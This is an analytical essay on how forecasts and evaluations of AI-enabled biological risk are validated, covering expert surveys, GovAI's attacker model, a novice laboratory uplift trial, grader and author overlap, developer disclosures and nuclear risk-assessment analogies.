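Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic was to kill more than 100,000 people, in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The median specialist put the annual chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team of virologists on a virology test. The generalists answered similarly, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study.

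The specialists considered thirteen possible AI capabilities. Their median forecast was 1.25% for a scenario in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards hard to bypass and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

The median forecast was slightly lower if half of all non-experts could make a virus than if the exam score was high, even though the first would be much stronger evidence of danger. The gap may be noise, since the panel was small, but the specialists seem to have treated success on the exam as about as alarming as the practical ability it stands in for.

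A forecaster's conditional estimates also have to agree with the unconditional one. If $C$ is the event that AI reaches the stated score in time and $E$ is the epidemic, then

$$P(E) = P(C)\,P(E \mid C) + P(\text{not } C)\,P(E \mid \text{not } C).$$

Someone who gives $C$ a 10% chance and accepts both medians must put the risk at about 0.17% if AI falls short, because $0.1 \times 1.5\% + 0.9 \times 0.17\% \approx 0.3\%$. If the chance of $C$ is above 20%, the two medians cannot both be right. Most participants thought AI would not match the top team until after 2030, so their figures could be consistent.

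OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025. Anyone who accepted the median forecasts should then have raised their risk estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%. Later that year, the institute surveyed a new panel of 77 people for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues. The panel's median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The comparison is loose because the panels had different members and the new question also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion, though the broader question should have raised the forecast.

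One explanation is that forecasters also account for whatever else the condition suggests. A specialist who expects a milestone after 2030 may read its arrival in 2026 as a sign that AI is advancing very fast in every respect, and raise their risk estimate for that reason. The 1.5% would then be a forecast for a world with unexpectedly fast AI progress, and would greatly overstate the risk that the test score alone implies.

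The medians also don't show how much the experts disagreed. In the later survey, a quarter of the panel put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a gap of at least 200-fold.

### Estimate, discuss, revise, combine

People who answer a survey may never hear each other's reasons. Structured expert elicitation adds a procedure for comparing them. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, followed one version, the IDEA protocol, in a two-hour online workshop. Each question took 15 minutes:

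1. Each expert read the material alone and wrote down an estimate, with a short reason (seven and a half minutes).
2. The experts saw each other's estimates and discussed them with a moderator, to clear up ambiguities and share evidence but not to reach agreement (five minutes).
3. Each expert gave a revised estimate (two and a half minutes).
4. The organisers combined the revised estimates mathematically.

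The experts estimated the chance that a criminal group attacking a large company would manage to create the malicious software it needed. Professional forecasters had earlier put this chance at 25% without AI. The test was Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, each listed with the fastest human team's solving time. The organisers chose five puzzles with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, the experts assumed it was the hardest puzzle the group's AI model could solve. They put the chance of success at 30% to 35% with the models of early 2025, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

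That last range is wide largely because the organisers had split the experts into two groups, which disagreed. On the fourth puzzle, Group A's published estimates averaged 52% before discussion and 58% after it, while Group B's averaged 33.5% and then 33%. Discussion widened the gap from 18.5 points to 25. Group A thought that many criminals have little technical skill, so a model that could solve such puzzles would help them greatly. Group B replied that a puzzle is a tidy, isolated problem, whereas real malicious software involves many connected ones.

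Group B questioned whether test results could be extrapolated to attacks. The workshop participants identified this disagreement but had no way to settle it. The five published estimates for that puzzle average 48%, a figure none of the five experts believed. The estimates were also not independent, because the members of each group had heard the same arguments.

The sample was also very small, with only seven experts answering every question. The organisers discarded answers from two people who had misunderstood what to estimate. Because the puzzles came in order of difficulty, some participants felt drawn to raise their estimate with each one. The disagreement still matters, because the groups disagreed most at the top of the Cybench scale, which is presumably where models that can break into AISI's hardest simulated network unaided would score.

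In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) extend the approach from one step to a whole attack. They break a scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success at each step and the damage. Experts first estimate these quantities for attackers without AI, then estimate how they would change if attackers had an AI model with particular test results. For each quantity, they give a most likely value and a range. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly draws random values from these ranges to produce a distribution of possible harm.

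People can notice when this kind of model is wrong. If it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, they can find the faulty estimate. That is harder when a developer has predicted only a "significant" rise. Murray, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that there is currently too little data on harm from AI to validate such models. They suggest that biology is an exception because the lack of attacks sets an upper limit on the risk, but two years without an attack set only a very loose limit.

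### The lone-attacker model, recalculated

Luca Righetti, who also worked on the institute's first survey, built the most detailed public model for biology. In a report for GovAI, he estimates the yearly chance that an individual or very small group starts an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. He divides potential attackers into three groups and multiplies the inputs for each one. Where the table gives two figures, the second assumes that AI has passed two thresholds: it enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus in a laboratory trial, and graduates using it write a satisfactory plan in a planning exercise.

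| | Laboratory biology doctorates | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$: people with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| $L$: share able to make a virus in a laboratory | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
| $O$: share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| $R$: people per million who would try in a year | 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |
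| Successful releases a year ($A \times L \times O \times R$) | 0.0060, then 0.0121 | 0.0016, then 0.0343 | 0.0005, then 0.0104 |

GovAI gives a release a 20% chance of growing into an epidemic ($E$). The yearly chance is therefore

$$0.20 \times (0.0060 + 0.0016 + 0.0005) = 0.16\%$$

without the AI capabilities, and

$$0.20 \times (0.0121 + 0.0343 + 0.0104) = 1.1\%$$

with them. These agree well with GovAI's published 0.15% and 1.0%, which come from simulations. They agree only if $O$ is the share of people who succeed. GovAI's summary tables label it as the share "caught or otherwise stopped", which would give 0.18% and 2.7%, but a more detailed table in the same report treats it as a success rate. The sixth input, the number of deaths, converts the chance of an epidemic into expected harm.

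The planning exercise has no visible effect on these numbers. GovAI assumes that any improvement in $O$ roughly cancels out, because the extra people who could now make a virus would be less capable on average than those who already could. Even an alarming result from the exercise would therefore leave this row of the model unchanged.

The laboratory trial accounts for only part of the increase too. Changing the inputs in turn gives the following:

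| Change, added to those above it | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| No AI help | 0.16% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Success also rises for doctorates (to 40%) and other people (to 1%) | 0.69% |
| Graduates and other people become twice as likely to try | 1.14% |

About a third of the increase comes from the result the trial would measure. The rest comes from Righetti's judgement that a model able to help graduates would help everyone else and lead more people to try. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the trial would not test either.

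### The input that no test measures

GovAI rates the evidence for three of the model's inputs as low: laboratory success, the willingness to try, and the chance that a release becomes an epidemic. Willingness ($R$) has by far the widest range. For people with doctorates and science graduates, GovAI's 90% range runs from a tenth of the central estimate to ten times it. Applying the same factors to all three groups, with the other inputs fixed, puts the chance of an epidemic with AI between 0.11% and 11%. GovAI's full 90% range, which allows for uncertainty in every input, is 0.15% to 13%.

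By comparison, if the laboratory trial found that 6%, rather than 11%, of graduates succeeded with AI, the yearly chance would fall from 1.14% to 0.82%. Even a flawless trial would barely reduce the uncertainty, because most of that uncertainty is about how many people want to cause an epidemic.

GovAI used rough comparisons to estimate how often people would attempt an epidemic attack. Known plots by science graduates who might have switched to an epidemic weapon suggest about 0.01 attempts per million people a year. Publicly listed attempts to assassinate American presidents suggest about 0.1, and GovAI assumes that epidemic attempts might be about as common. Survey respondents' forecasts for science graduates ran from 0.01 to 100. GovAI gave the survey less weight because some answers looked unreasonably high, and chose 0.03. Public records miss plots that police stopped quietly. For the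 poison ricin, some specialists thought the true number of people trying each year was more than 30 times the public count.

Uncertainty about willingness matters less for relative risk. If the true figure is ten times higher than estimated for everyone, the chances with and without AI both rise tenfold, and AI still multiplies the risk by seven. The model is therefore better at estimating how much AI changes the risk than at estimating the risk itself, which a developer needs to know if it has promised to keep expected deaths below some number.

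Using 1.0% as that figure is also a problem because GovAI's headline estimates are medians. Suppose somebody thinks the yearly chance of an epidemic is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The median is 1%, but the probability they should give to an epidemic is the average, 3.7%. If GovAI's uncertainty follows a log-normal curve, which is lopsided in the same way, a median of 1.05% with a 90% range from 0.15% to 12.75% implies an average of about 2.6%. Wide uncertainty is therefore a reason to estimate expected harm as higher.

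The 11 specialists and superforecasters who reviewed the model supplied their own inputs. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, close to GovAI's estimates. The reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's numbers, which may have anchored theirs, so this agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be. Even so, some reviewers' 90% ranges for the same input did not overlap.

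### Predicting the laboratory trial

Nobody can yet score these forecasts of epidemics, but the Cambridge laboratory trial produced results that forecasters had tried to predict. Before those results came out, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity specialists and 17 virologists how many novices would complete all three core tasks. The median forecasts were as follows:

| | Internet only | With AI |
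|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity specialists' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The groups are small, but this order held more than three-quarters of the time when Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasters. Chance in the trial does not explain the gap between the 27% and the observed result, because four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 13%.

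The virologists' error was mostly in overestimating novices, and it may be that people who know how to do laboratory work find it hard to imagine how a beginner fails at it. Their median forecasts imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 1.3, while the superforecasters' imply a factor of 2. The observed ratio was 0.79, so the virologists came closest on this measure. In percentage points, the superforecasters were slightly closer, with a predicted gain of 8 compared with the virologists' 10.

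Participants in the first survey expected models to match top virologists on a test years later than they did. Forecasters in the second greatly overestimated how much models with that ability would help novices. Both errors would follow from believing that test scores and practical help are more closely linked than they are. That belief also supports the 1.5% forecast, so the trial is a reason to trust that forecast less.

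Forecasters changed their estimates of an outbreak only slightly after learning the results. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey three months later, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change is defensible, since the trial tested one set of models on harmless tasks, and the outbreak question also covered laboratory accidents, which have nothing to do with whether models help novices.

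Accidents also complicate the forecasts for future trials. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how likely an outbreak would be if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold increase in laboratory success about doubled the estimated risk. If accidents accounted for 0.2 percentage points of both estimates, however, the estimated risk of a deliberate outbreak would have risen from 0.1% to 0.5%, which is also fivefold. Researchers would have to ask about accidents and attacks separately to find out which attackers and barriers forecasters have in mind.

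The forecasters who best predicted novices' laboratory work in the trial still disagreed widely about the risk of an outbreak, so their skill did little to settle how large that risk is. Among the 15 most accurate, the median estimate was 0.18%, but the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a 70-fold range.

The whole panel's forecasts did move closer together in the second survey. By then its members had seen each other's forecasts as well as the results, so some may have copied the majority. Agreement among the panel also doesn't make a trial's result certain. For a repeat of the trial in 2026, half the panel predicted a success rate with AI between 6% and 7.5%. But if the true rate were 7%, chance alone could easily produce two to nine successes in a group of 77, which is 3% to 12%.

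### Eighty-five experts in 2005

An older survey allows a rough check on forecasts of attacks themselves. For *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005), the American senator Richard Lugar asked 85 security experts to estimate the chance of a nuclear explosion in an attack, a biological or chemical terrorist attack with many deaths, and a radiological "dirty bomb" affecting much of a city.

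| Type of attack | Within five years: median (average) | Within ten years: median (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 10% (16.4%) | 20% (29.2%) |
| Biological | 10% (19.7%) | 20% (32.6%) |
| Chemical | 15% (20.1%) | 15% (30.5%) |
| Radiological | 25% (27.1%) | 40% (39.8%) |

*Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) reports that none of these attacks had happened nearly two decades later. This doesn't by itself show that the experts were badly wrong, because an attack with a 10% chance of happening would not happen nine times out of ten. Four years after the survey, the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) joked that 2010 would have to be gruesome for the five-year estimates to be valid.

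If the ten-year medians were right and the four types of attack were independent, the chance of seeing none of them was

$$0.80 \times 0.80 \times 0.85 \times 0.60 = 0.33.$$

A sceptic who had given each type of attack a 2% chance would have put the chance of a quiet decade at 92%. The quiet decade therefore favours the sceptic by a little under three to one. If the same rates had applied to the next decade, the experts' median estimates would have implied an 11% chance of twenty quiet years, and the sceptic would be favoured by about eight to one. That is fair evidence that the experts' estimates were too high, but it is well short of proof. The only experts who were definitely wrong were those who called an attack certain, such as the four who gave 100% to a nuclear attack within ten years and the three who gave 100% to a chemical one.

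Lugar warned that the survey was not a scientific poll, but Booker and colleagues found that most later documents quoted its numbers without that warning. The most misrepresented figure may be the combined risk, which Lugar put at "as high as 50%" over five years and up to 70% over ten. The survey had no question about combined risk, yet GovAI's report describes the 50% as the experts' estimate. Booker and colleagues could not work out how Lugar got these numbers. Combining the medians as if the attacks were independent gives 48% and 67%. Lugar may have rounded those figures and treated them as upper limits because, as the survey notes, the risks are not independent.

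Other warnings are harder to score. *Biological Terrorism Threat Is Increasing, Report Says* (Kellerhals, 2008) reports that an American commission thought a terrorist attack with such a weapon was more likely than not by the end of 2013, unless the world acted decisively. No such attack occurred. The commission's defenders can say that the world did act, much as defenders of AI tests can credit safeguards for the absence of attacks.

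### Good at 20%, untested at 0.3%

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this requires many forecasts whose outcomes are known. Superforecasters have such records, mostly from tournaments on geopolitical questions, and this is a good reason to listen to them about a laboratory trial whose results are due within months.

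A forecaster's track record is a much weaker reason to trust a forecast of 0.3%. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.3% to each of a series of unrelated events and none of them happens. By the rule of three, it would take 200 such events to rule out a true rate above 1.5%, and 1,000 to rule out one above 0.3%. At one forecast a year about one kind of epidemic, collecting that many would take centuries. A researcher could instead combine forecasts of 200 different kinds of rare event, but a forecaster who judges earthquakes well, with long records to consult, might still judge bioterrorism badly.

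Ordinary scoring rules also barely separate low forecasts. The Brier score, a common one, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If 2028 passes without an outbreak, a forecast of 0.01% will score 0.00000001 and a forecast of 0.725% will score 0.00005. Both scores are almost perfect, even though one forecast is about 70 times higher than the other.

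Researchers can still check whether forecasters follow their own conditional forecasts once results arrive. Parry and colleagues' panel forecast a 0.7% risk of an outbreak if 25% of novices succeed with AI in a future trial, and a 1.3% risk if half do. The panel expects 7% to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If a new trial reaches 25% and the panelists leave their risk forecasts at 0.2%, their conditional forecasts would be a poor basis for deciding how to respond to a test score.

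## What if the same experts write, score and validate the tests?

Most substitute criteria depend partly on specialists' judgement about which bottlenecks matter, whether a plan would work, or how much a test score should raise the estimated risk. Few people are qualified to make these judgements, and some of them also write the tests. If the people who write a test also supply the standard for judging it, the test and the standard may agree for reasons unrelated to real attacks.

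Psychologists call this criterion contamination, a flaw in which a test or its makers influence the standard that researchers use to validate it. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a guide from a society of workplace psychologists, gives the example of a supervisor who rates an employee's decisions after learning that the employee got a top score on a reasoning test. Let $X$ be the test score and $T$ the employee's true performance, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them. If knowing the score shifts the rating by $k$ for each unit of $X$, the rating is $R = T + kX$, and its correlation with the test is

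$$\text{corr}(X, R) = \frac{\rho + k}{\sqrt{1 + 2k\rho + k^2}}.$$

For a worthless test, $\rho$ is 0, but a $k$ of 0.5 still produces a correlation of 0.45. According to the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), a correlation of 0.40 between a test and a measure of performance would not be unusual, so the worthless test would look like an ordinary one.

The council warns that contamination is most serious when the same thing distorts the standard and affects the test. The American armed forces used to check their aptitude tests against training grades, which came largely from written exams. Verbal ability could raise both scores and grades without making anyone better at the job. Hazard proxies that ask for written answers have the same problem if researchers validate them against specialists' marks for written attack plans. A model that writes convincingly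 may do well on both, though neither measures whether anybody could carry out the plan.

### Circles in design, grading and forecasting

If designers ask specialists which bottlenecks matter, and later ask the same specialists whether the finished test covers them, the test can hardly fail that check. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting developers' tests, includes an example paragraph that justifies a troubleshooting exam in much this way. It calls the exam a good proxy because expert consultants often describe troubleshooting as a necessary step towards a weapon. If the consultants are wrong about that, asking them again won't reveal the mistake. The exam would overstate the risk if lack of troubleshooting skill never stopped anyone, and understate it if a model helped with a step that the consultants had overlooked.

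Grading can become circular when graders know which participants used AI and expect AI to help. Medical evidence suggests that this matters mainly when grading takes judgement. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found that unblinded assessors exaggerated treatment effects on subjective outcomes, but that the bias was negligible across subjective and objective outcomes combined. A later review, *The impact of blinding on trial results*, also found signs of exaggeration but rated most of the evidence low-certainty. Marks for a written plan are therefore more vulnerable to this bias than a machine's count of living cells. A grader who expects AI to help would probably overstate uplift, while one whose employer wants to release the model might understate it.

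Forecasters may raise their risk estimates after a high score only because biosecurity researchers presented the test to them as a measure of risk. That could help explain why the specialists surveyed by Williams and colleagues found a high exam score about as alarming as practical ability. Parry and colleagues conclude that the Cambridge trial "appears to capture an important dimension of biorisk", partly because forecasters raised their estimates when told to imagine that more novices had succeeded. But those higher estimates only show that forecasters believe the trial is relevant. If the way a test is presented does influence forecasters, it would usually lead them to overestimate the risk. Researchers could measure this effect by telling half the panel that an exam tests laboratory knowledge and the other half that the same exam tests AI risk.

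### The same names on several papers

SecureBio made the Virology Capabilities Test, helped to attach a risk estimate to it, and helped to determine that a model had passed. Two of its staff, Jon Sanders and Seth Donoughe, were among the 13 people who wrote the survey by Williams and colleagues on how far the risk would rise if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. SecureBio then helped the Forecasting Research Institute establish that o3 had done so.

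Luca Righetti wrote GovAI's risk model and is also an author of the survey and a senior author of the Cambridge trial. The table lists these and other roles, taken from the papers' author lists and acknowledgements.

| | Virology Capabilities Test | Expert survey | Cambridge trial | GovAI's risk model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luca Righetti | | Author | Senior author | Sole author |
| Seth Donoughe | Works for its maker | Author | Helped with design and operations | Discussed it with Righetti |
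| Jon Sanders | Works for its maker | Author | Helped with design and operations | |
| Jasper Götting | Lead author | | Adjudication committee | |
| Kathleen Vogel | | | Advisory board | Reviewer |

None of this is misconduct. It makes sense to ask people who understand how laboratory work fails to write exam questions, advise on trials and make forecasts. The people involved also disagree with one another. Vogel wrote a book questioning how analysts assess bioweapons threats, and GovAI thanks both Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Brent in its report, though they take opposite sides on tacit knowledge.

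Overlap between these roles can still produce errors, as research on tools for predicting violence suggests. *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) compared studies by the tools' designers with studies by other people. The diagnostic odds ratio was 6.22 in the designers' studies and 3.08 in the others. This ratio is the odds that a tool flags someone who goes on to offend, divided by the odds that it flags someone who doesn't. If a tool wrongly flags 30% of non-offenders, a ratio of 6.22 means that it flags 73% of offenders, and a ratio of 3.08 means that it flags 57%. None of the 25 studies by designers or translators disclosed the conflict of interest.

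That evidence is limited because only 12 of the 104 samples came from designers, and the gap was no longer clear when Singh and colleagues counted only people rated as high risk. Designers may also apply their own tools more skilfully. Two earlier reviews had found no such gap, but tool designers wrote one and supervised the other. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* describes a commercial tool whose lead developer is an author of most of its validation studies. That review implies no wrongdoing but calls for other researchers to replicate the results.

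By analogy, the most likely error from a test maker's involvement is that the test will look more relevant to risk than it is. GovAI's model has a subtler problem. Righetti used the survey as one source for the model's inputs and later checked some of the model's results against the same survey, so part of the agreement was built in. The circularity is fairly weak, because Righetti gave the survey little weight for several inputs, including the chance that a released virus would start an epidemic. But the agreement still shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

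The Cambridge trial had better protection against bias from its designers. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Righetti worked on the design and the writing but not on data collection or analysis. Götting's committee decided who counted as a regular attender without knowing who had used AI. The trial also didn't show the large effect its designers had planned for, so their expectations did not determine the result.

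Some of those involved in the trial could have preferred a reassuring result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Staff from several developers helped with design and operations. According to the paper, funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

### What developers disclose

Developers usually choose, run and interpret their own tests. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports evaluations it ran under its own safety policy and concludes that the model does not advance the frontier of capability. Human trials are rarer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one by Anthropic and none by six other developers. Anthropic's trial had eight to ten people in each group, and an outside consultancy, Deloitte, did the grading.

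Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of four biological exercises, which differ in how far they depend on the company's own judgement:

- Bio-Probe asks the model to predict which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. OpenAI wrote the test, but the experiments supplied the answers.
- EUREKA-Bench grades new methods in computational biology for accuracy and novelty. OpenAI believes this is a useful proxy for creativity that could lead to dangerous research, but the quoted passage offers no evidence for the link.
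- Sequitur Research, an outside group, tested how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could run alone. OpenAI had set no threshold for a worrying result.
- Two specialists tried to draw new ideas for biological threats from the model and found it weak at this. OpenAI published their verdict but withheld the details, which could be dangerous.

An outside evaluator doesn't necessarily provide an independent standard. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes SecureBio as an independent evaluator, and it is separate from OpenAI. But SecureBio tested the model partly on benchmarks it had made itself, so any mistaken assumption in those benchmarks would also affect its assessment.

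STREAM would make such problems easier to find. Under its 28 criteria, a developer should name the threat model behind each test, describe the graders, and report how closely they agreed. The developer should also state which scores would indicate that a dangerous capability is present or absent, whether it chose those scores before the test, and what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong. It should report any notable disagreement about what the results mean. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion.

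The standard covers only the quality of reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues state that a report can comply even if its tests are badly flawed. A developer could openly describe a circular validation and still comply fully. The standard also came from the same small field. Righetti is its corresponding author and wrote the earlier checklist it builds on, and Donoughe is a co-author.

### Five judges with one assumption

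Close agreement between graders can be misleading. Suppose five specialists estimate the chance that a novice using a certain model would finish a laboratory project. Each multiplies the chance that the model supplies a workable plan by the chance that the novice can carry it out. They estimate the chance of a workable plan at 45%, 50%, 50%, 50% and 55%. All five trained in similar laboratories and assume that a novice with a workable plan succeeds 80% of the time.

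Their estimates are 36%, 40%, 40%, 40% and 44%. The average is 40%, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 36.5% to 43.5%. Now suppose a large trial finds that the model does supply a workable plan half the time, but that only 10% of novices with one can carry it out. The true answer is

$$0.5 \times 0.1 = 5\%.$$

The judges are off by 35 points. Their agreement shows reliability, which means that another judge of the same kind would give a similar answer. It doesn't show validity. If all judges share an error $b$, and their separate errors have a standard deviation of $s$, the expected squared error of the average of $n$ judges is

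$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}.$$

Adding judges reduces only the second term. With a hundred such specialists, the interval would narrow to about half a percentage point either side of 40%, but the estimate would still be 35 points off.

If a sixth judge who has taught beginners answers 5%, the average falls to 34%, closer to the truth, but the standard deviation rises from 2.8 to 14.5. An organiser who selected judges for agreement would drop the only one who was right.

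The same five judges could still rank models correctly. If three models supplied workable plans 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, the judges would estimate 16%, 40% and 64%, while the true figures would be 2%, 5% and 8%. A shared assumption of this kind distorts estimates of risk more than comparisons between models.

### What would break the circles

Blinded grading is the simplest remedy for written plans, though a specialist may recognise a model's style. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their main outcome and analysis in advance, stops them from choosing a favourable measure afterwards. Blinding also helps if researchers later change that measure. After the Cambridge sessions ended, Hong and colleagues cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, to match what their own staff could achieve. They made the change before learning which participants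 had used AI, so they could not have chosen it to favour either group. Neither blinding nor preregistration would help if the trial's tasks were irrelevant to an attack.

Using separate panels to design and validate a test addresses that problem better, but only if the panels think differently. Replacing the five judges with five others with the same training would not correct the error. GovAI chose some reviewers because their published views differed, but acknowledges that showing them Righetti's draft first risked anchoring them.

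Adversarial collaboration goes further, because opponents design a study together and agree in advance which results would count against each of them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and her critics could design such a study on the role of hands-on skill, with each side predicting in writing how many novices would succeed in an unfamiliar laboratory. Even if they still disagreed about attacks, they would have to accept the same count of successes.

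Reviewers can also look for bias directly. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), the research institute RAND gave reviewers a full statement of the authors' conflicts of interest and asked whether the study's design could favour the parties with those conflicts. This takes little effort, but reviewers can only assess the evidence that the authors present, while outside replication produces new evidence. Hong and colleagues have published their analysis code, so others can check the calculations, but a new team would have to choose its own tasks to test whether the original choice mattered.

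Having experts forecast a trial before anyone knows its result provides a partly independent check on their judgment. They can't adjust their answers to fit the result, and their forecasts can be compared with laboratory measurements. Parry and colleagues' panel and the Cambridge trial's designers had both expected AI to help novices far more than it did. If researchers had asked another panel instead of running the trial, they would probably have taken its agreement as confirmation. But specialists from the same field had chosen the trial's tasks, and the result can't show whether the forecasters' estimates of an outbreak are right.

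The field may not have enough people to do all of this. Of the 46 specialists in the survey, only 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Separate panels of ten to design tests, grade them and forecast the risk would need 30. Deloitte, which graded Anthropic's trial, also employs one of the six specialists who reviewed GovAI's model. It makes sense to save the scarcest experts for questions that need their knowledge, such as whether a test omits an important step. Statisticians can analyse a trial and superforecasters can predict its result without knowing anything dangerous.

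Secrecy makes independent checking harder still. GovAI's estimate of a 20% chance that a released virus starts an epidemic relies heavily on private conversations with experts, and the report omits some of the reasoning because it is sensitive. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show withheld details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which would publish a statement about what it saw. But if the institute relied on the specialists who had advised the developer, it might accept the same mistaken assumptions.

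## How do other fields validate models of rare catastrophes?

Nuclear regulators, seismologists and insurers have used models of rare disasters for decades. They can't check each prediction against many outcomes, so they test parts of a model separately, study near-accidents, or gather evidence from many places at once. Evaluators of AI could copy several of these methods, although attackers, unlike reactors and fault lines, respond to the people who study them.

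### A reactor in pieces

Engineers estimate the chance of a reactor accident through probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident that has rarely or never happened into smaller failures that happen fairly often. An event tree starts with a disturbance, such as a power cut, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree traces one of those system failures back to the broken parts that could cause it.

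Suppose a plant loses outside electricity once in 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. Two emergency generators should then start. Each fails one time in 50, so the chance that both fail separately is $0.02^2 = 0.0004$. A shared fault, such as bad fuel, also disables both one time in 1,000. The fault tree adds these to give 0.0014. If both generators fail, the operators have a 10% chance of not restoring power before the core overheats. The event tree multiplies the steps:

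$$0.05 \times 0.0014 \times 0.1 = 0.000007 \text{ a year},$$

or about once in 143,000 years. An analyst who forgot the shared fault would get 0.000002, which is too low by a factor of 3.5, even with perfect data on each generator.

In 1972, the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering, to apply this method to entire reactors. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that Stephen Hanauer, the commission's technical adviser, was persuaded but troubled by the plan. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the resulting *Reactor Safety Study* in 1975. The study estimated the chance of a core-damage accident at about 0.5% a year for a fleet of 100 reactors, according to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016).

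The NRC then asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group could not tell whether the estimated probabilities were too high or too low, but it was sure that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). The study had too little data, used some wrong statistical methods and dealt poorly with shared faults. It is also impossible to prove that an event tree includes every possible accident. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the study's findings might be right but nobody could measure whether they were.

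Other analysts disputed how serious the problem was. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study had most likely overestimated the average risk by a factor of 12 and that its error range was too narrow by a factor of 13.

Lewis and colleagues nevertheless called the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more. The study had identified small leaks of coolant, disturbances to normal operation and human error as important sources of risk, but the NRC's research and regulation did not yet reflect those findings. Six months later, the Three Mile Island accident began with a routine disturbance. Coolant escaped through a stuck valve, and operators' mistakes worsened the accident. One accident can't validate a model, but this one suggests that a risk assessment can identify the right weaknesses even when its estimate of total risk is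 unreliable.

### Parts, near-accidents and totals

Pumps, valves and generators fail often enough for engineers to count the failures. Siu and colleagues report that the failure rates in risk assessments generally agree with those the NRC found in operating records. For whole safety systems, the assessments agreed reasonably well with the records in four of five types, and there was too little experience to judge the fifth. Some agreement is expected, because analysts derive their failure rates from operating experience. Estimates of how often accidents would begin are a more independent check, because early assessments took them from expert judgement. Later records showed that these estimates were too high.

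Good data on a plant's components can't show that a risk model has left out a kind of accident. The 1975 study gave only a cursory analysis of a serious fire that year at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and analysts built detailed fire models only after learning from that fire. Later, a French study found that a reactor shut down or running at low power could be about as risky as one at full power, and regulators had to add those conditions to the analysis too.

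The NRC looks for such surprises through its precursor programme, which it set up in 1979 in response to the Lewis review. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains how staff examine events at operating plants and calculate how close each came to core damage. For an event such as a power cut, the score is the probability of core damage given that event. For a fault that persists, the score is the increase in that probability while the fault lasts, and the fault counts as a precursor if that increase is at least one in a million.

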